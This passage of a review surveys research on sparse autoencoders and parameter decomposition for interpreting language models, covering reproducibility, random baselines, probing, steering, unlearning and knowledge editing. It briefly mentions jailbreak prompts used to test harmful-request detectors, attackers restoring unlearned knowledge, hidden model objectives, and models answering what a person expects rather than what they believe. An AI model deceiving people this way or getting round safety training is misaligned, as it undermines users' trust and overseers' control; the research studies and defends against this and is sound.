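Transcoders narrow this gap because they approximate a step of the computation, and researchers now use them to draw graphs of how latents influence one another. But even a good transcoder is a new network trained to reproduce the original's outputs from the same inputs, and it may do so by a different method. Other researchers try to divide the weights directly.

### Missing concepts

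The survey's last criticism is practical. Researchers looking for a particular concept often find no latent, or small group of latents, that represents it. There are impressive exceptions, such as a study Sharkey and colleagues cite in which a single latent tracked whether sentences were grammatically acceptable more accurately than the dataset's official labels did. In another study they cite, autoencoders trained on ordinary pretraining text had no good latents for refusing harmful requests, but autoencoders trained on chat conversations did. The latents therefore depend on the text researchers choose for training, even though the method was supposed to find the network's own units.

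Sharkey and colleagues offered several explanations. The network may not use the concept in the form people do, the training text may be too narrow, or the dictionary may be too small. Makelov and colleagues had found another possible cause in their name task. When two relevant properties had even slightly different strengths, the autoencoder often learned only the stronger one.

An experiment by Korznikov and colleagues suggests that the rarity of some features is also a large part of the problem. They generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four autoencoder designs with settings that matched the data, using 3,200 latents with about 20 active. In a realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the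 activations. However, TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common ones.

When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9 per cent of them and the other three designs found almost none, with BatchTopK finding three out of 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on every input, which allows fewer alternative solutions. They don't expect the advantage to carry over to real models, because TopK did no better than other designs in their tests on language models. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike features in real text.

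The experiment still shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without finding most of the features. The bias towards common features is especially inconvenient for safety work, because the behaviours developers most want to detect are often rare. A larger dictionary wouldn't necessarily help, as these autoencoders already had one latent for every feature.

### Whether two runs find the same latents

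If an autoencoder recovers a network's own features, retraining it from a different random starting point should give roughly the same latents. Paulo and Belrose tested this in January 2025, the month the survey's preprint appeared. They trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order. They then paired latents across the two autoencoders to make the overall match as close as possible. A pair counted as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

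Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared between runs. For an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were shared. With nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical run appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries had less overlap between runs. Some unmatched latents were easy to interpret, such as one for definite articles and other words common in legal language, so a single run misses interpretable latents that appear in another. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up activations but not a universal list of features.

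Later work is less discouraging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent reappeared. About 52 per cent were stable, meaning they had a match in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, with a match in no more than 5 per cent. These numbers aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used a different model and a smaller dictionary.

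The unstable latents were also active less often, and their explanations more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. To allow for the difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more.

Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but as a group they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so the instability wasn't simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but a latent in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. Many different sets of latents within a plane can reconstruct everything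 in it. This fits Bhalla and colleagues' account of curved concepts, though it doesn't prove that all unstable latents have this cause.

More training reduced the unstable share, but only to about 8 per cent, where it levelled off after 10 billion tokens. At a similar level of sparsity, the older ReLU design with a sparsity penalty had only 0.3 per cent unstable latents, but it accounted for less of the variation in the activations (83 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for TopK).

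Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this trade-off by pooling latents from several runs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the latents that reappeared most often and trained the resulting dictionary briefly. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. However, this method requires training several autoencoders to get one, which adds to the problem of how much compute dictionaries take.

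Even if every run found the same dictionary, a latent might be active on different inputs in different runs. Nelson and colleagues prove that this can happen, and the dictionary with six latents is an example. The first two features together form a vector that the decoder can build exactly from one latent at strength 1, or from two others at strength 1 each. Two encoders could therefore share the dictionary but represent the same input as containing different features.

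Nelson and colleagues also give conditions that largely rule this out. The most important is that the squared length of the reconstruction should be close to the sum of the squared strengths for combinations of latents that actually occur. In the example the sum is 2 and the squared length is 1, so the condition fails badly. They changed the standard TopK design to fit these conditions, for instance by letting latents take negative values so that one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. The new version was more stable and more accurate than standard TopK. This is probably the most direct improvement in consistency so far, but consistent latents could still be the wrong ones.

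### Random networks and random dictionaries

Researchers often judge latents by automatic interpretability scores. One language model reads examples of text that activate a latent and writes an explanation. A second model uses the explanation to predict where the latent will be active, and the score reflects how often those predictions are right.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether high automated interpretability scores require a trained network. They replaced the weights of Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. In many settings the scores were close to those for the trained models, especially for the larger ones. A random network has learned nothing about language, so a high score alone doesn't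 show that a latent reflects something the network learned.

In the random networks, the latents mostly responded to one token or a few at every depth, but in the trained networks they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. A random network still passes on information about which token it has received, and an autoencoder can recover that information. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random networks and better measures of how abstract a latent is.

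Stability is one useful check. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their test on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, but the automatic scores could remain high.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest, and in another they did the same with the encoder directions. In the third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move at most about 37 degrees from its random starting point. The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

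| Autoencoder | Variation explained | Accuracy with one latent | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The second column shows how well the single best latent identifies a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing measures whether researchers can change one fact about a subject, such as the country that Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on automatic interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

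Korznikov and colleagues argue that if partly random dictionaries do this well, a good score on these tests can't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. For the accuracy test, a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents will contain some that match a given concept by chance. They describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders.

The results support that more limited conclusion. The soft-frozen version comes closest to full training overall, but it is also the least random. A direction that turns by 37 degrees can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any feature, a strong resemblance in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular. The versions with completely fixed directions did clearly worse at reconstruction and causal editing. Across several models and layers, the fully trained autoencoders explained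 significantly more variation in all 30 comparisons with a frozen version. On each of the other two tests, they did significantly better in about two-thirds of the comparisons.

The stability results also count against the idea that training barely moves latents from their random starting points. Different runs begin with unrelated directions, yet half the latents in GPT-2 end up nearly the same in almost every run, so something in the activations must have caused this agreement. That doesn't show that the network uses those directions. Korznikov and colleagues have also not yet applied their random baselines to transcoders or crosscoders.

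## Whether interpretability methods beat simpler ones on practical tasks

A dictionary can miss many of a network's features and still be good enough for a particular job. Sharkey and colleagues therefore also judge interpretability methods by what people can do with them, such as debugging a classifier. The highest standard is a fair comparison with relevant baselines, on real tasks that researchers haven't picked because the method does well on them. Without such comparisons, the field may develop methods that only work on simple tasks and under the best conditions.

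Sharkey and colleagues report complaints that the field often left out baselines that don't involve interpretability and evaluated its own tools leniently. They also quote Krishnan's 2020 objection that the focus on interpretability presents one possible solution as if it were the problem. For example, a bank that wants its lending model to be fair may be able to test and correct the model's decisions without knowing how the model reaches them.

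Sharkey and colleagues concede that interpretability methods "do not currently outperform black-box baselines", which use only a model's inputs and outputs. They argue that a method can still be worth developing if it performs about as well as the alternatives, because further progress could soon put it ahead and it may offer insight that the others lack. This is reasonable if the gap is small and researchers have some idea how to close it. Around the time of the preprint, several groups measured the gap for sparse autoencoders.

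### Probes built from autoencoder latents

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, chose a task on which they expected autoencoders to help. An ordinary probe can use every dimension of an activation vector, so it may learn accidental patterns when the data are scarce or poor. If an autoencoder's latents correspond to real concepts, a probe limited to a few of them should be less likely to do so. Neel Nanda and Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the survey, also worked on the study.

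The researchers collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They ran the texts through Google's Gemma 2 9B and recorded the last token's activations at layer 20. To build an autoencoder probe, they converted these activations into latents and kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two answers. They then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of those latents into a probability. The baselines were logistic regression on the original activations and four other standard classifiers.

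They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a random "yes" example a higher score than a random "no" example. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

With this many datasets and methods, autoencoder probes would sometimes beat the baselines by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose methods as a practitioner would have to, without seeing the test data. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on the test data. They did this once with only the baselines and once with the autoencoder probes included. If autoencoders were useful, including the probes should have raised the test scores.

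With plenty of balanced data, an autoencoder probe won the validation round on 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then made the task harder in four ways:

- They cut the training data to as few as two examples.
- They varied the share of "yes" examples from 5 to 95 per cent.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- They tested probes on texts that differed from the training texts, such as translations.

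Autoencoder probes did not meaningfully improve results on average in the first three cases. In the fourth, which covered eight datasets, they often did worse than plain logistic regression.

One of these failures was easy to trace. A single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations its AUC dropped to 0.64 because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A reader who saw only its automatic label, "mentions of living rooms", would have expected it to work in French too.

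A team at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset. That team used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues adopted the Anthropic team's method, the share of datasets on which autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. They then improved the baselines in a similar way, by adding a probe that learns which tokens to focus on. The share fell to 8.7 per cent, which means more than half of the apparent wins had depended on a weak baseline.

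The researchers compared eight autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024 and found that newer designs tended to do slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. They also warn that probing is only a stand-in for general usefulness, and that even a dictionary of a model's true features might improve probes only a little.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar test on a single practical task. They trained probes to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests that contained a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around the model's safety training.

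The training data combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. The team added four jailbreaks and some misleading cases, in which a harmful-looking text came with a harmless instruction such as counting its words. The harder test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with two new jailbreaks and new harmless instructions. The team expected a probe using a few meaningful latents to handle these unfamiliar prompts better than an ordinary linear probe.

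Instead, the linear probe generalized better than the probes built on autoencoder latents. Its AUC was 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 latents fitted the training data and handled new prompts of the same kind, but it was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

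To test whether the autoencoders had lost relevant information, the team trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations. Its AUC was only 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the original activations for familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. So the autoencoders had discarded information about harmful intent that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. This loss is probably only part of the explanation. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and a dictionary may represent misleading patterns just as well as relevant ones.

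The comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders because they had helped to clean the data. One of the latents that best separated the two original collections responded to question marks, which led Smith and colleagues to notice that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed such differences before the final test, which also stopped the linear probe from learning them. They think they might have found the problems without autoencoders by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and checking which tokens it responded to most, as Kantamneni and colleagues had shown.

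### DeepMind's decision to cut back

After these results, the DeepMind team gave lower priority to research on understanding and improving sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues write that their own test alone would not have justified the change. They also considered other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge. The few clear successes seemed niche to them, such as using latents to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). A concept this simple is probably easy for an autoencoder to find.

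In an exchange with the interpretability researcher Sam Marks, one team member also pointed to internal faults of autoencoders, such as missing features and latents that stay off when they should be active. The team member argued that if the method were as good as people had hoped, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". The team was also pessimistic about transcoders and crosscoders, and suspected that the field had invested too much in all of these methods. However, it kept autoencoders as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour and said it might return to them if someone made progress on their main faults.

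The negative results are less independent than they look. Nanda worked on both probing studies, and his DeepMind colleague Arthur Conmy worked on both the harmful-intent test and the best-known study of removing knowledge. The main tests all used small Gemma models, mostly with the same public set of DeepMind autoencoders. But Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results on Llama 3.1 8B, using another group's autoencoders. There is good evidence that these autoencoders make poor probes, but less evidence about larger models or better dictionaries.

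Marks raised a different objection to the team's reasoning. He argued that even if an autoencoder broke activations down perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe limited to a few of those concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary one. The experiment tested whether classifiers do better when they rely on a small set of sensible concepts, and that could be false however good the autoencoder was. Smith and colleagues partly agree, and say they are no longer sure that probes using even an ideal autoencoder should outperform ordinary ones.

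The objection weakens the harmful-intent test as evidence about what autoencoders have found inside a model. It matters much less to someone who needs a detector, since the linear probe was nearly perfect and took less compute. The team member also replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that such a large one suggested the autoencoder had failed to find the right concepts.

### Steering compared with prompting and finetuning

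To make a steering vector for baseball, a researcher can collect some responses that mention baseball and some that don't. The researcher records the model's activations at one layer for both groups, averages each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. The result is a direction *v*, which the researcher scales to length 1. While the model writes a new response, the researcher changes the activation *h* at that layer for every token:

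*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength. Raising it usually makes the model write more about baseball at first, but also makes it more likely to ignore the user's question or write badly. With an autoencoder, the researcher can instead use a latent's decoder direction as *v*, as in the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. This avoids collecting examples for each concept, but someone still has to find the right latent.

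The obvious alternative to steering is to tell the model in a prompt to mention baseball. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering against such prompts and against finetuning, which trains the model further on examples. The comparison used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. A separate language model wrote the prompts and 144 training examples per concept.

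A language model then judged the steered responses. It gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which gives low scores more weight. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any of the three makes the overall score 0. For the steering methods, the researchers used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to measure the score. They also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text. The table gives averages over the two layers for steering and over all four for detection.

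| Method | Steering, 2B model (0–2) | Steering, 9B model (0–2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| LoReFT, finetuning that adjusts activations | 0.71 | 0.77 | not tested |
| LoRA, finetuning that adjusts weights | 0.64 | 0.59 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, one trained vector per concept | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Difference between averages | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
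| Autoencoder latent, matched by label | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen with examples | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.92 |

The gap in steering is far too large for the survey's reply to explain. Prompting scored more than four times as high as autoencoders on the smaller model and more than six times as high on the larger one. Prompting's score rose by half on the larger model, presumably because that model follows instructions better, while the autoencoders' score hardly changed. The gap may well be wider for today's much more capable models. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, came much closer to prompting. It trains a single vector for detection and steering together, so one direction can work reasonably well if researchers optimise it for that.

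Detection went better for the simple interpretability methods. A difference between averages did slightly better than asking a language model whether the concept was present. This is a weak exception to the survey's statement about black-box baselines, because the language model could answer only 0, 1 or 2, which makes it hard to rank texts finely. The texts were also probably too easy to tell apart, since a classifier that just counted words reached 0.91.

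The last two rows of the table help explain why autoencoders did badly. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from labels that an automatic system had given to the autoencoders' latents, and many of these labels were shallow or wrong. When they used labelled examples to choose a better latent for each concept, detection rose from 0.70 to 0.92, but steering didn't improve. The linear probe also detected concepts well but steered poorly, so a direction that reveals a concept doesn't necessarily make the model write about it.

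Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrated autoencoders because their latents were poorly labelled. They relabelled latents of Gemma 2 9B using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts by topic. A latent that was active mostly on posts tagged "baseball" received that label. They filtered out latents with little direct effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and label for each forum. Steering with these latents scored close to the LoRA results from AxBench but below prompting.

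This is a real improvement, but the test was easier. Wu and colleagues started with a concept and had to find a latent for it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen started with the latents and kept the ones that best matched a topic. A user who wants a particular concept may therefore still find no good latent. Jørgensen and Hansen also reused the LoRA scores from the earlier paper, which used different concepts. Prompting did better on their simpler labels than on the original ones, and LoRA might have too.

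Their result is more informative about the labels themselves. Once relabelled, the latents scored nearly as well as prompting on including the concept. Dropping the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference, so latents that were active on a topic usually also made the model write about it. The remaining gap must have come mostly from less fluent or less relevant responses. Jørgensen and Hansen describe this kind of steering as controlled damage to the model and don't recommend it for products.

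Other steering methods have come closer to prompting's performance by imitating its effects. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains a simple steering model to reproduce the changes a prompt makes to activations. Its main finding is that steering strength should vary from token to token, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. The method compares favourably with prompting on AxBench. Prompting remains better on IFEval, which tests more complex instructions that a single direction can't represent. So on simple concepts, steering now meets the survey's standard of similar performance, though this result didn't come from autoencoders.

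### Removing and editing knowledge

Unlearning means removing some of a model's knowledge, such as private data or information about biological weapons, without making the model worse at anything else. A prompt is a poor solution because users can often get around it, so a method that works inside the model might have an advantage.

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove knowledge from two Gemma models with about two billion parameters each. They used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous biology knowledge. Setting the relevant latents to zero had little effect. The researchers had to set them to negative values whenever they would have been active, which gave the model the opposite of the biology direction. Changing a single latent this way made the model unable to answer some of the questions,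 with very little damage to other subjects.

To remove more topics, Farrell and colleagues had to change several latents at once. The side effects grew, and were similar to or larger than those of Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), an existing method that finetunes the model's weights. They concluded that either autoencoders or the ways of intervening on them would have to improve to match finetuning. Sharkey and colleagues cite the study as a sign that latents don't quite match human concepts. If "biology" latents also contribute to other subjects, that could explain why suppressing many of them causes wider damage.

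Researchers have since tried to intervene more selectively. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) proposes fixing the values of latents only under certain conditions. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) also argues against finetuning because it can be expensive and sensitive to its settings, it can degrade the model when developers make repeated unlearning requests, and attackers can often restore the lost knowledge with a little more training. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) uses autoencoder features to guide finetuning. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* and *Neuralyzing the Trace* followed in September 2026.

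However well it performs, a method that only changes activations leaves the knowledge in the weights, so anyone who can download the model can run it without the intervention. Such a method could suit a company that runs the model on its own computers, but it wouldn't protect an openly released one.

Editing is harder than removal because the model has to give a specific new answer and adjust related answers to match. The best-known attempt is ROME (Meng and colleagues, 2022). To find where a model stores a fact, they scrambled its representation of the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and then restored the original activations one place at a time to see where this brought back the right answer. The search pointed to MLPs in the middle layers. They then changed the weights of one of these MLPs so that, for example, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

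Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that ROME's search for where a model stored a fact was no guide to which layer was best to edit, and that edits often worked just as well in layers where the fact did not seem to be. ROME had looked like a good demonstration of an explanation leading to better control, but a successful edit didn't confirm the account of where the fact was stored, and the account wasn't what made the edit succeed. Sharkey and colleagues conclude from this and other criticism of ROME that the field had not yet found the right parts of a model to change. They also raise the possibility that pieces of knowledge belong to large, overlapping mechanisms, in which case it may be impossible to edit one fact without affecting others. Autoencoders have not settled the matter, since a partly random dictionary did as well as a trained one in a fact-editing test by Korznikov and colleagues.

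### Discovering concepts nobody specified

The best defence of autoencoders is that most of these tests used them for the wrong job. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) observe that in probing, steering and unlearning, the researcher names a concept at the start. There are already many good ways to act on a named concept. A probe on the original activations has at least as much information as one on an autoencoder's reconstruction, and prompts can steer chat models because developers have trained them to follow prompts. But these alternatives can't easily produce a list of concepts that nobody had thought of.

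Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses about texts. Suppose a publisher knows how many people clicked on each of its headlines and wants to know why some got more clicks than others. Researchers train an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, pick the latents that best predict clicks, and have a language model describe what each one responds to. A description such as "mentions economic inequality" becomes a hypothesis about what attracts readers. In a 2025 study by Movva and colleagues, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using older methods of text analysis, and human raters found them more helpful. The study meets the survey's standard because it showed that autoencoders outperformed serious alternatives.

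Peng and colleagues also explain why a latent's unreliability matters less when it is used to suggest a hypothesis. Researchers can then label the headlines directly for the suggested concept and test whether it predicts clicks. This test can correct for relevant headlines that the latent missed. A latent used as a detector or steering vector gets no such test, so all its faults affect the result.

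In their other main example, Anthropic researchers asked a model to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme in advance. Intervening on the model confirmed this. The discovery about the model is interesting, but Peng and colleagues cite no comparison with other ways of making it. In several of their other cases, autoencoders revealed something about a dataset. For example, one study found that the human preference data used to train chat models often favoured toxic responses.

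The distinction between known and unknown concepts fits the results of 2024 and 2025 well, partly because Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing many of them. Methods for discovering unknown concepts still need to be compared with baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues found that an ordinary probe also exposed the labelling errors that a latent had first revealed in a grammar dataset. In another of their datasets, a latent for punctuation showed that AI-written texts tended to end in a full stop and human texts in a space, and an ordinary probe led them to the same finding. Marks mentions an exercise in finding a model's hidden objective, in which searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to autoencoders.

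Marks thinks most of interpretability's value lies in cases that the distinction between known and unknown concepts leaves out, such as when people know which concept worries them but have no data that isolates it. His example is a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. If all the professors in the training data are men and all the nurses are women, no labelled example can show whether the classifier relies on gender or on the job. An ordinary probe has the same problem. Someone who can read the latents could find the ones about gender and switch them off. Marks and his colleagues did this successfully, but someone later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but he still expects interpretability to help where no list of words would do, such as in telling whether a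 model gives the answer it believes or the answer it expects a person to believe.

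## Other ways to divide a network into parts

Two sparse dictionaries can describe the same activations about equally well and still list different parts, and no accepted theory determines which list is right. Researchers lack a satisfactory definition of a feature, so they can't check directly whether a dictionary contains the right ones. It's also unclear whether superposition is how networks really work or only a useful way to describe them. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that the field needs clearer concepts than superposition alone provides.

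Sharkey and colleagues think the field can make progress before defining "feature", because even confused concepts can be useful. In the 1820s, for example, Sadi Carnot worked out the limits of steam engines while wrongly treating heat as a fluid. Similarly, researchers can use an autoencoder latent to form a hypothesis about why some headlines attract more clicks, and test it without settling what a feature is. A vague concept is much less useful for showing that a list of a network's parts is complete.

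Sharkey and colleagues suggest looking for firmer foundations in theories of why networks generalise, because mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the structures that make generalisation possible. They mention several theories, but none had led to a practical way to find a network's parts.

### Computing more functions than there are neurons

Most work on superposition is about how networks store features, but networks also compute with them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. The network received 100 numbers between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and had to return *x* + ReLU(*x*) for each, which doubles positive numbers and leaves negative ones unchanged.

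The network spread each function over several neurons, with each neuron contributing to several functions. This worked better than giving one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignoring the other 50. Researchers call this sharing of neurons "computation in superposition" when it depends on few inputs being active at once. Braun and colleagues used the more cautious term "compressed computation" because they suspected that their network depended less on sparse inputs than the theory suggests.

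Computation in superposition makes a network harder to divide into parts. Neither a dictionary of activations nor a study of individual neurons would show how the weights compute the 100 functions. The theory could also limit how many features researchers should expect to find, because a layer may be able to store more features than it can compute with. Lucius Bushnaq, one of the survey's authors, has worked on the mathematics of this problem. Sharkey and colleagues note that computation in superposition has received much less attention than storage.

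### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from a network's weights, which carry out the computation. Researchers try to write the weights as a sum of components, of which only a few matter for any one input.

The network that stores five features as a pentagon is a simple example. Its weight matrix has two rows and five columns, and each column is the direction of one feature. If only the third feature is active, only the third column matters. The natural components are therefore five matrices that add up to the original, each with one of its columns and zeros elsewhere. An older technique such as singular value decomposition could find at most two components, because the matrix has only two rows.

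Braun and colleagues, including three of the survey's authors, introduced the first method of this kind in January 2025. In attribution-based parameter decomposition, researchers train the components with three losses:

- The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the sum of the components and the original weights.
- For the minimality loss, researchers use gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to an output. They keep the *k* components with the highest estimates and train them to reproduce the output on their own.
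- The simplicity loss penalises components that involve more directions or layers than they need.

The method recovered the five columns of the pentagon network with almost exactly the right directions, but made them about 10 per cent too short. In the network with 50 neurons, it found a component for each of the 100 functions, although some components also included part of a second function.

The method was impractical for larger networks because each component was as big as the whole network, so 100 components took 100 times the memory. The results also depended heavily on *k*, which nobody would know in advance for a real model. Gradients are also often a poor guide to a component's importance.

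Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems. They divided each weight matrix *W* into much smaller pieces:

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + *u*ₙ*v*ₙᵀ

Each piece, called a subcomponent, measures how far the incoming activations point along *v* and writes that amount along *u*. A subcomponent of a 768 by 3,072 weight matrix takes 3,840 numbers to describe, while the full matrix has about 2.4 million. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can represent computation in superposition.

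The researchers also replaced the fixed *k* and the gradients. They trained small extra networks to predict how important each subcomponent is for a given input, on a scale *g* from 0 to 1. During training, they multiply each subcomponent by

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with *g* = 1 always stays at full strength, while one with *g* = 0 can end up at any strength between nothing and full. One loss penalises changes in the network's output and another penalises high values of *g*. The training therefore favours a low *g* wherever the network can do without the subcomponent.

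Switching off all the unimportant subcomponents together would be a simpler test, but it can miss subcomponents that matter. If one subcomponent raises the score for "Paris" by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both changes nothing, although each matters on its own. A decomposition with a separate component for every sentence in the training data, each giving the right output for its sentence alone, would also pass the simpler test perfectly. It would explain nothing, because it would be a lookup table. This decomposition fails when components for other sentences are partly switched on, because they interfere.

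The stochastic method recovered the expected mechanisms in all the toy networks, including some on which the earlier method had failed, and the shortening almost disappeared. It also corrected Braun and colleagues' division of the 50-neuron network's output weights into about 100 components, one for each function. The new method instead found a single large mechanism that the network used as a whole for every input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey attribute the earlier result to a bad choice of *k*. They had initially considered both answers possible, even for a network this small, so such mistakes will be harder to notice in a language model.

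### Decomposing a small language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (April 2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied parameter decomposition to a full language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They decomposed about 28 million of the parameters, leaving out the weights that convert tokens to vectors and back. Sharkey was again one of the researchers, and by then he and Bushnaq were at the start-up Goodfire.

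Their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition, adds a stronger test. Random strengths for the unimportant subcomponents rarely produce the most damaging combination, so the researchers also search for it by repeatedly adjusting those strengths to change the output as much as possible. They then train the decomposition to keep the output nearly the same under the combination they find.

A second addition keeps unrelated mechanisms separate. Two mechanisms that write in the same direction *u* can merge, because *uv*₁ᵀ + *uv*₂ᵀ = *u*(*v*₁ + *v*₂)ᵀ is a single subcomponent. If the model needs each mechanism on *n* tokens, with no overlap, a plain penalty on importance comes to 2*n* whether they merge or not. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a penalty of *n* log₂(1 + *n*) for a subcomponent that the model needs on *n* tokens. This penalty totals 2*n* log₂(1 + *n*) if the mechanisms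 stay separate and 2*n* log₂(1 + 2*n*) if they merge, which is higher by almost 2*n* for large *n*.

The decomposition used just under 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were important for each token. When the researchers kept only the important ones, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. When they set the others to random strengths, it did about as well as it had after 27 per cent. The 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4, which replaced the activations of a single layer, had scored 10 per cent on a similar measure, but the comparison is rough because the models are so different.

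Some of the problems the survey describes with sparse dictionaries do not seem to apply to this method. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders trained on the same model, the number of latents used grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. The strict removal test explains the difference, because if the method split one mechanism into many specialised copies, switching several of them on together would make the output too large and point it in the wrong direction.

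The method also works on attention layers, where a single computation can be spread over several heads. In the second layer, one subcomponent of the query weights and one of the key weights together made several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention, while removing most others had little effect.

The comparison with transcoders is less conclusive. With each method's usual training, parameter decomposition predicted text better for the same number of active parts, but it had the advantage of being trained on the model's final output. When the researchers trained and tested the methods on the same range of objectives, it was no longer clearly better. Once they ignored subcomponents with very low importance, the rest were about as easy to interpret as the latents of ordinary transcoders.

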